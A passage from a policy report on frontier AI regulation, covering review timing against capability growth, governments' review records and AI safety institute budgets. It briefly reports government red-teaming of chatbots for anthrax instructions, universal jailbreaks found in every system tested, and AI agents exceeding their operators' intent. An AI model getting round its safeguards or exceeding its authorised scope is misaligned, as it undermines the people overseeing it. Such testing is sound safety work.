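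|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | ARI's proposed disclosures | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| One year | California's advice on its definitions | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| Two years | From the start of EU enforcement on models to the reviews of August 2028 | 100 times | 11 times |
| Four years | The EU's reports on the whole Act | 10,000 times | 120 times |

A report does not change the law by itself, so the real interval is longer. The EU's Digital Omnibus went from proposal to law in about eight months, which is quick for an amendment. At METR's current rate, time horizons would grow nearly fivefold over a similar period.

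The four-year figure is arithmetic and should not be read as a forecast. Kinniment and colleagues report that the best public models can now do tasks that take people up to 27 hours. A task a hundred times longer would take more than a year of full-time work. One ten thousand times longer would take about 135 years, so METR could not time a person doing it. Even for shorter tasks, some of the human times are estimates. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

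The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong. That would change the date at which models reach a given level by only about four months, which matters little for scheduling a review. Small errors in the doubling time matter more the further ahead one looks. With a 10% error either way, an estimate of tenfold growth in a year could mean 8 to 13 times, and an estimate of ten-thousandfold growth in four years could mean about 4,500 to 29,000 times. The reanalysis could not rule out a larger error in the doubling time, which could arise if METR used more skilled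 people to time the harder tasks.

The trend might also slow down. An earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning and could not keep increasing that share so quickly. METR's November figure is still equivalent to tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

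Another limit is the kind of work that METR measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so companies can train a model on huge numbers of problems. Models are weaker where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

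The gap is also large in everyday work at AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their staff use AI. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam finds that the gap is widening, which means that abilities at work are growing more slowly than the chart suggests. If the ratio were constant, real work would lag the benchmarks by about a year and a half at METR's growth rate.

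A tenfold longer horizon also does not make a model ten times as dangerous. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no benchmark has a scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement. The trend's relevance to regulators depends on the risk. METR's tasks are a reasonable guide to whether a model can break into a computer network, because that is software work with an obvious test of success. They are a much poorer guide to whether a model can manipulate voters.

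Even on the slower trend, a list of required tests could be out of date within a year, while a duty to report serious incidents will probably still make sense after four years, whatever happens to time horizons. The EU can leave its broad duties unchanged until 2029 partly because its computing threshold and the companies' own frameworks can change sooner. A statute that fixed the tests and thresholds would need amending much more often.

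### Whether reviews happen on time

All of this assumes that governments carry out the reviews they schedule. *Are regulations achieving their objectives?* (Gibson and Kenche, 2023) reports that only about one in four members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, systematically requires reviews of regulations after they take effect.

In Britain, ministers making secondary legislation must include a clause requiring a review, usually within five years, or explain why one would be inappropriate. Departments completed 72% of these post-implementation reviews on time between 2016 and 2018, but under 40% in the next two years, partly because of the pandemic, according to *Is regulation working as intended?* (2021) by the Regulatory Policy Committee, an official watchdog that checks the quality of the reviews. In 2023, Gibson and Kenche still put the share completed on time since 2018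 at under 40%.

The environment department did worse and had finished none of its reviews on time. Britain's environmental watchdog found that, of the 56 reviews the department had to carry out, 49 were late or missing and the other seven were not yet due (Local Government Lawyer's *Regulator criticises Government departments for failing to hold post-implementation reviews*).

In 2025 the Regulatory Policy Committee began publishing the number of overdue reviews and writing to the officials in charge.

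| Date | Overdue reviews in Britain |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Over 80 |
| December 2025 | 47 |
| May 2026 | 47 |
| November 2026 | 40 |

*Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (Regulatory Policy Committee, 2026) explains that the number of overdue reviews stayed at 47 for months because new reviews became overdue as fast as departments finished old ones. *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations* (Gibson, 2026) reports that departments get a reminder 12 months before each review is due. The new business department still had six overdue reviews in November. It had inherited two of them from the disbanded technology department, which had promised to finish its reviews by April.

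Public pressure seems to help. The environment department, which once had 63 overdue reviews, was up to date by November 2026. In Australia, the prime minister chases ministers whose reviews are late, and an official body publishes a list of them. Gibson and Kenche found that close to 100% of required reviews there get done. Australia has fewer to complete because it requires reviews only of regulations with a large effect and of those that ministers made without a proper assessment. But a frontier AI law would be important enough to get the same attention, and a prime minister could easily keep track of one review.

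The British duty applies to secondary legislation, but a frontier AI law would start with an Act of Parliament. *Did you get the memo?* (Chesterman, 2020) describes how little priority government and Parliament give to reviewing Acts. In 2020, for example, ministers set up a review of how people can challenge official decisions in court before anyone had examined the effects of the previous reform, in 2015. A British AI Act would therefore need a review clause of its own.

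The EU's record is better. The Commission has a policy of evaluating an existing law before proposing to change it, and it did so for 72% of relevant proposals in 2021 and almost 90% in 2022. Most of these evaluations were not separate studies, though. In 2022 the Commission's scrutiny board saw only eight standalone evaluations, compared with 70 assessments of new proposals, because officials may evaluate the old law and argue for its replacement at the same time. Their evaluation may be less impartial if they have already decided to change the law.

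The European Court of Auditors examined four European Commission departments in 2018 and concluded that the Commission's system for reviewing existing laws compared well with those of most member states (LUMSA's *About ex-post review of legislation and better regulation*). But it also found that review clauses, though common, were often unclear. Without agreed definitions, one clause may require a full study of a law's effects while another requires only a short report on whether governments have applied it.

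### Whether reviews change anything

Even completed reviews "very rarely" lead to changes in the regulations they examine, according to Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee, quoted by Gibson and Kenche. That is not necessarily a failure, since a review may find that a regulation works. But *From review to reform* (2026), by the same committee, reports that in many cases nobody followed up a well-supported recommendation to amend a regulation. The committee wants each recommendation to have a timetable and a named official responsible for it.

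Gibson chairs the committee and has an interest in making reviews look neglected and important. The counts of late reviews are easy to check because the committee publishes them by department. The committee gives no figure for its claim about ignored recommendations, which makes that claim harder to assess.

The review of England's 5p plastic bag charge came too late. It should have informed ministers' decision to double the charge and extend it to small shops, but they made that decision in February 2021 and the review appeared in May. The committee rated the review "not fit for purpose".

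Gibson and Kenche think reviews suffer because they bring ministers little political reward. A minister gains more from announcing a new policy than from reviewing an old one, and a review may reveal a mistake by the minister's own party. Even a good recommendation needs parliamentary time. A department that misses its legal deadline faces no penalty, and few outsiders have the money or the motive to take it to court.

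Frontier AI regulation might be different, because it gets far more attention than most regulation. But attention can also lead governments to change a law without waiting for the review. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, two years before the Act's first major reviews. Australia changed its plans after a breach and California after a veto, not because of a review clause.

Earlier reviews would not necessarily solve the problem. When British officials proposed moving reviews from five years to two, Gibson and Kenche warned that reviewers might learn only whether departments had introduced a regulation properly, because its effects could take longer to appear. A premature review can be worse than none if it uses up the staff and political will needed for a later one. Timing reviews is difficult for AI because models change within months, but evidence about a law may take years to collect.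 Yearly reviews make more sense for updating thresholds, tests and lists of risks, which officials can compare with the latest models, than for judging whether a law has made disasters less likely.

A sunset clause can force ministers to reconsider a regulation. From 2010 the British government put such clauses in many new regulations, requiring a review within five years and expiry within seven. A department that wanted to keep a regulation had to review it first. Gibson and Kenche think this could be effective, but point out that ministers may let an unwanted law lapse without studying it or extend a popular one without a review.

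Britain also had to narrow a sunset clause because it covered too much. In September 2022 ministers introduced a bill under which all the EU laws that Britain had kept after Brexit would expire at the end of 2023 unless someone decided to keep them. Ministers first counted more than 2,400 laws, but the true number was close to 4,000. Officials could not review them all in time, and businesses didn't know which would survive. In May 2023 the government limited the clause to a list of 600, nearly all of them obsolete or duplicated elsewhere.

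A single frontier AI statute would not create such a workload. The danger is that it could expire during a political deadlock, when legislators agree that a law is needed but not on what it should say. A government could reduce that danger by letting only the most experimental parts expire, such as compulsory tests, and making the duty to report incidents permanent.

### Canada's lapsed bill

The parliamentary calendar can also affect whether a bill becomes law. Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, as part of a larger bill on privacy. The Act would have put duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems and left much of the detail to later regulations. It was still in committee in January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and the parliamentary session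 ended. Unfinished bills lapse at the end of a session, so the Act lapsed after two and a half years in Parliament without being voted down.

Seventeen months later, in June 2026, Mark Carney's government published a national AI strategy after months of delay. It promised new privacy laws and a scheme to certify trustworthy AI products but gave no details of the regulations (Riehl, 2026, *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*). Carney said more information would follow within weeks. Conservatives and independent experts called the 50-page document "very short on details", and Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* listed timelines among the omissions.

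The strategy set dates for its economic goals, including up to 250,000 new jobs from AI adoption by 2031 and an increase in the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034 (Ha (2026), in *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*). Anyone can check in 2034 whether Canada has reached 60%, but the government set no date for a safety law, so nobody can say that it is late with one. In September Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety (Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*).

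As Canada's experience shows, a government that delays for a year may not be able to legislate when the year is over. The simple calculation leaves out this risk. In the earlier example, waiting saved 10 and allowed harm worth 6, a net gain of 4. If there is also a one-in-three chance that an election or the end of a session will delay the law by two more years, the expected extra harm is 1/3 × 2 × 6 = 4, which cancels the gain.

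That risk is highest late in a parliament's term. The American bills on frontier AI have only weeks left to pass before the current Congress ends. Australia plans to introduce its bill in 2027 and must hold an election in 2028, so a delay of a few months could leave the bill unfinished when Parliament dissolves.

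## What governments spend on testing and overseeing frontier models

A government that wants to judge frontier models has to pay people who can test them, whether or not it has passed a law. Britain's AISI has the largest known budget for this, roughly £60 million to £80 million a year before an increase that ministers announced in October 2026. Its American counterpart gets about a tenth of that. Both figures are rough because governments announce sums that cover different periods and kinds of work.

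### From headline totals to yearly amounts

News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a press report from May 2026, puts government funding for AISI at £360 million and gives expected funding of about $10 million in 2026 for the American centre, CAISSI. At the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (£120 million to $161 million), £360 million is $483 million, so Britain seems to spend about 48 times as much as the United States.

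But the American figure covers one year, while the British one is a total with no stated period. The £360 million probably includes money from 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government gave £100 million to the taskforce that became AISI.

The 2025 Spending Review, which set British departments' budgets for several years, is a better starting point. It gave AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Converting that to a yearly amount takes three steps:

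1. **Find the period.** DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, a budget document from the former technology department, shows that the review set day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and capital budgets up to 2029–30. Counting from April 2026, that is three years or four.
2. **Divide.** £240 million over three years is £80 million a year, and over four years it is £60 million.
3. **Decide whether to keep the range.** The British government counts research and development as capital spending, and AISI does research as well as day-to-day work, so either period could apply to part of the money.

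Australia's institute has A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. At an assumed rate of 50 pence to the Australian dollar, that is £3.7 million a year.

The table uses the same method for the other bodies, converting Canadian dollars at 54 pence each. "Not researched" means we did not look for a figure, and the government may still publish one.

| Body | Sum and period | Yearly amount | Staff | What the money or staff cover |
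|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AISI | £240 million over three or four years | £60–80 million | Over 100 technical staff | Testing, research and grants |
| United States: CAISSI | About $10 million in 2026 | About £7.5 million | Not researched | Testing and standards |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years, from the 2024 budget | About £5.4 million | Not researched | Research on risks, and testing |
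| Australia: AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million over four years | About £3.7 million | Not researched | Testing, and advice to ministers and regulators |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | S$50 million from 2022, period not researched | Not calculated | Not researched | A wider research centre on digital trust |
| EU: AI Office | Not researched | Not researched | More than 125 in 2025 | Enforcing the AI Act, and promoting AI |
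| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |

On this basis Britain spends eight to eleven times as much as the United States, a far smaller gap than 48 times. The American figure is less reliable than the others because it comes from a press report, but it is plausible, since Congress also set aside up to $10 million for the centre in 2024. The exchange rates matter much less, because a 10% error in the Australian or Canadian rate would not change the order of the countries.

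Spending per person would be a poor measure, because testing whether a model can help with biological weapons costs about the same in a country of 28 million people as in one of 340 million.

### What the totals include and leave out

AISI gives some of its money to outside researchers, for example through a £5 million fund that offers up to £200,000 per project for work on AI security (Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*). These grants may lead to better tests later, but they don't pay anyone to test the next model. A government with no grant programme could therefore do as much testing on a smaller budget.

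Staff numbers allow a rough estimate of how AISI's budget is divided. DSIT (2026) reported in its last annual accounts that AISI had grown to more than 100 technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI pays less than the private sector. If each technical employee costs an illustrative £150,000 a year, including pension and office space, together they would cost about £15 million, between a fifth and a quarter of the yearly budget. The rest would cover computing, grants, other staff and equipment.

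Headcounts can also mislead. The AI Office's staff include people who support European AI companies and fund research, so the number examining frontier models is likely to be far below 125. Budgets can understate the cost of the work when staff are on secondment. If an institute employs 20 people and borrows another 20 from agencies that go on paying them, its accounts show only half of what its work costs. Other agencies may also do part of the testing. In the United States, the Energy Department's nuclear specialists have helped to test what models know about nuclear weapons, so CAISI's $10 million understates the federal effort.

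Official accounts don't always show what governments spend on testing and oversight. The 2025–26 estimates combined DSIT's spending on AI with spending on broadband, the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator in a single line of about £347 million, which doesn't show how much AISI spent. The government has since disbanded DSIT, which will make it harder to compare spending across years.

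Companies contribute as well. In early 2026 OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI do what people intend. With support from Microsoft and others, the project had more than £27 million, according to the government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The £27 million is therefore not all public spending, since it includes money from OpenAI, one of the companies whose models AISI tests.

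### Britain's October 2026 package

John Healey, the chancellor, announced new money for AI on 24 October, four days before the Budget. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts the total at more than £700 million, covering both AI safety and British technology firms. Of this, £415 million is for security (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

| Item | Public money | Purpose |
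|---|---|---|
| AISI | £120 million | Test new AI systems, do research and develop technical standards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Use AI to detect and track biological threats |
| Other biosecurity work | £65 million | Strengthen surveillance and develop medical countermeasures |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Use AI to find weak points in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
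| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Use AI agents to improve cyber defences |

Only the first item pays directly for examining frontier models. It makes up 29% of the security money and about 17% of the £700 million. The other four mainly defend against attacks and disease. They may save more lives than testing, since they would help against a pathogen or a hacker whatever tools the attacker used. But they don't help a government judge whether a developer has made its model safe.

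The line that announces AISI's £120 million names no period, although the same release promises £10 million "per year" for studying AI's effect on jobs. The detailed Budget tables are the place to look for one. Until the period is known, the yearly increase could be almost anything:

| If the £120 million runs for | Yearly increase | AISI's yearly budget with the increase |
|---|---|---|
| One year | £120 million | £180–200 million |
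| Three years | £40 million | £100–120 million |
| Four years | £30 million | £90–110 million |

The money would raise AISI's budget by at least half if spread over three years, or more than double it for a single year. A testing body can't easily use a one-year increase, because it has to recruit specialists who want job security.

OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the new laboratory up to £200 million in "AI model credits", which let it use their models without paying the usual price. It can use the credits only to run those companies' models, whereas it can spend the £100 million on staff and equipment, such as a virologist or a freezer. The two sums are therefore not equivalent, although the laboratory could claim £300 million of resources in total, two-thirds of it from companies. The credits also probably cost the companies less than £200 million. If running the models costs a quarter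 of the list price, for instance, the full amount of credits would cost them £50 million.

### What the testing money buys

A larger budget can change the result of a test. In July 2026, AISI advised people to read any estimate of a model's cyber abilities alongside the amount of computing used in the test, and warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)).

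Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 5% of attempts, and each attempt costs £1,000 in computing. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Attempts | Cost of one test | Chance of discovering the ability | Cost of ten such tests on 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £10,000 | 40% | £1.5 million |
| 60 | £60,000 | 95% | £9 million |

With ten attempts, the testers would more likely than not report that the model can't do the task, but a criminal who can afford 60 attempts would probably get the model to do it. In this illustration, the more thorough testing programme would cost more than CAISSI's yearly budget, but AISI could afford it several times over.

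AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT, or about one a month over the 29 months between its launch and March 2026. The number doesn't show how thorough each test was. Some of the work is slow and manual. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how four AISI specialists spent a day in May 2026 trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax, and turned to a custom algorithm when the chatbot refused.

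AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models and has tracked how well safeguards work. In December 2025 it reported that safeguards were improving and that its testers needed much longer than before to find a "universal jailbreak", a way around all of a model's safety rules. But it had found weaknesses in every system it tested (UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025)).

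AISI also found that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were ahead of that trend, according to *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). Any government can use that finding without paying for it, which partly excuses the low spending of smaller countries, though someone still has to pay for the tests.

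The number of flaws is an imperfect measure of value, because a developer might have found some of them without AISI's help and a tester can raise the count by reporting trivial ones. Better measures would be how many serious flaws the developer fixed before release, and whether it ever delayed a release because of AISI's findings. Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports a thousand or more potential vulnerabilities, but these were in the government's own computer systems, and two pilot projects separate from AISI's work found them by using AI.

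Funding has been less reliable at securing access to models. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States that could safety-test it. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and News Times reports that experts widely cited them. AISI's expertise probably helped it get access, since developers benefit from good testing. But *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that by late September Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model, although AISI's budget had not changed. AISI was able to resume testing in October after the British government worked with the developers and with Washington.

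Testing also requires spending on containment that budgets rarely show. In September, Narayan told Parliament about cases of AI agents going beyond what their operators intended, including one that AISI itself had reported. A public body that tests dangerous abilities has to contain the models as securely as a developer should, which leaves less money for further tests.

### Do countries without a statute spend more on testing?

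A government that can't compel developers to cooperate might spend more on building a testing institute good enough that they cooperate voluntarily. Ministers who don't want a law might also fund testing to show that they are doing something. Both reasons could explain Britain's spending.

| Jurisdiction | National law on frontier developers | Yearly spending on the testing body |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | None | £60–80 million |
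| United States | None at federal level | About £7.5 million |
| Canada | None | About £5.4 million |
| Australia | None yet, but the government plans one | About £3.7 million |
| EU | Binding duties, with fines | Not researched |
| South Korea | Binding duties, with small fines | Not researched |
| Japan | Framework statute without penalties | Not researched |

All four known yearly figures come from countries without a national law on frontier developers, so they can't show whether such countries spend more than countries with one. Britain spends roughly 20 times as much as Australia, so the lack of a law doesn't by itself lead to a large budget.

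Even complete figures would prove little. With only seven cases, one unusual government can create or hide a pattern, and Britain is unusual. It hosted the first AI safety summit, it has many AI researchers in London, and two successive governments backed the institute. The cause of any pattern would also be unclear. Worry about AI may lead a government both to pass a law and to fund testing, while a government that already has a good institute may feel less need for a law.

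Countries also differ in who pays for testing. The EU's AI Act makes developers evaluate their own models, so companies pay for tests that taxpayers would fund in Britain. The AI Office could therefore oversee a lot of testing on a small budget. Australia may provide better evidence in a few years, because its planned law would require developers to submit models for the institute to check. If the institute's budget stays at A$7.5 million a year after these duties start, the checks will probably be shallow.

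Narayan used the history of factory inspection in October to argue that laws need institutions to make them work (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when Britain appointed its first four inspectors to cover thousands of mills. This is a good argument for funding AISI, but the inspectors also had a statute that let them enter a mill without its owner's consent. The example therefore supports both spending money and passing a law, and Britain has so far done only the first for frontier AI.

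### Charging developers

Regulated companies, rather than taxpayers, can pay for oversight. Financial firms cover the whole cost of the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the FSA's successors, through compulsory fees. American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their medicines since 1992. Fees could also work for frontier AI, where a few rich companies create most of the need for testing.

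Suppose Britain wanted to raise £80 million a year from five developers. It could do so in several ways:

- **An equal fee.** Each developer pays £16 million. This is simple but would be hard on the smallest of the five.
- **A fee based on revenue.** A developer with half of the group's revenue pays £40 million. This is fairer, though officials would have to decide whether to count revenue in Britain or worldwide.
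- **A fee for each model.** If the five release 20 models a year, each test costs £4 million. Developers would then have a reason to submit fewer models or to call a new one an update.

A fee for each model would work especially badly in a voluntary system, because a company could avoid it by declining the test. Companies could also refuse to pay the other two fees unless Parliament made them compulsory. Charging developers can therefore fund a regulator that a statute has created, but it can't replace the statute.

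Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income. Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills, and in 2025 an EU court annulled the decisions because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. A government that wants to charge frontier developers can expect the same scrutiny of the legal basis for its fees.

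Fees can also make a regulator dependent on the companies it supervises. If five companies funded a regulator equally and one left the country, the regulator would lose 20% of its income, so ministers might hesitate to drive a company away. American drug companies negotiate their fees alongside targets for how quickly officials review new medicines, which puts pressure on officials to work fast. A compulsory levy whose size doesn't depend on test results avoids the worst of these problems, particularly if the government guarantees the regulator's budget when a company leaves.

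### Paying private evaluators

Governments could also leave much of the testing to private firms and check the firms instead. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help set the requirements for evaluating models in sensitive areas such as critical infrastructure. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which already checks the competence of testing laboratories, could then certify firms that meet them. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, would lower the cost of starting such a firm. The UK government has put £11 million into a separate fund for new assurance technology.

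Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the British AI assurance industry supports 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The government estimated in 2025 that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. That would require growth of about 80% a year for five years, so the estimate is better read as an ambition than a forecast. Most assurance work concerns ordinary business uses of AI, and far fewer firms can test whether a frontier model would help someone build a weapon.

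Accrediting private evaluators would save less public money than it might seem to, because officials would still have to check their work, perhaps by repeating a sample of their tests. If AISI repeated one private test in ten, it would do a tenth of the work but still need experts in every field the firms covered. AISI would also have a conflict of interest if it helped particular firms grow and then advised on whether they were competent.

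In the usual commercial arrangement, the developer chooses and pays its evaluator, which gives the evaluator a reason to please the developer. ARI's regulator-controlled fund would weaken that incentive. The regulator could weaken it further by assigning evaluators to developers, so that firms could not win more work by being lenient.

### When developers supply the resources

OpenAI and Anthropic's credits for the biosecurity laboratory raise a milder form of the same problem. The laboratory will study diseases, not decide whether its donors' models are safe, so it has no direct reason to favour them. HM Treasury described the credits as "a vote of confidence" in Britain's AI talent and its work on biological threats, and scientists may well achieve more with them than with £100 million alone.

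The gift still affects the government, which is deciding whether to regulate the donors. If the laboratory built its disease surveillance on two companies' models and the credits then ran out, it would have to pay to keep using the models or rebuild its software around something else. A minister considering a strict testing law would know that the donors could decline to renew the credits, and that could influence the decision even if nobody made a threat.

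The Alignment Project is closer to AISI's central work. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the project's funding, and AISI also tests OpenAI's models. That share is too small to give OpenAI control of the research programme, and the results could benefit every developer. But if AISI published a mild evaluation of an OpenAI model, critics could reasonably ask whether the gift had influenced it, and AISI would find it hard to prove that it had not.

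Fairly cheap precautions would help. The government could publish the terms of each gift, including who may see the laboratory's queries and whether a donor can delay publication. It could require donors to commit for several years, so that they can't withdraw support after an unwelcome finding. The laboratory could keep its software compatible with open-weight models, which no company can switch off. AISI could refuse company money for anything connected with evaluations, as auditors refuse gifts from the firms they audit.

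None of these precautions would make AISI fully independent of developers, because the resource it needs most is the unreleased model itself.
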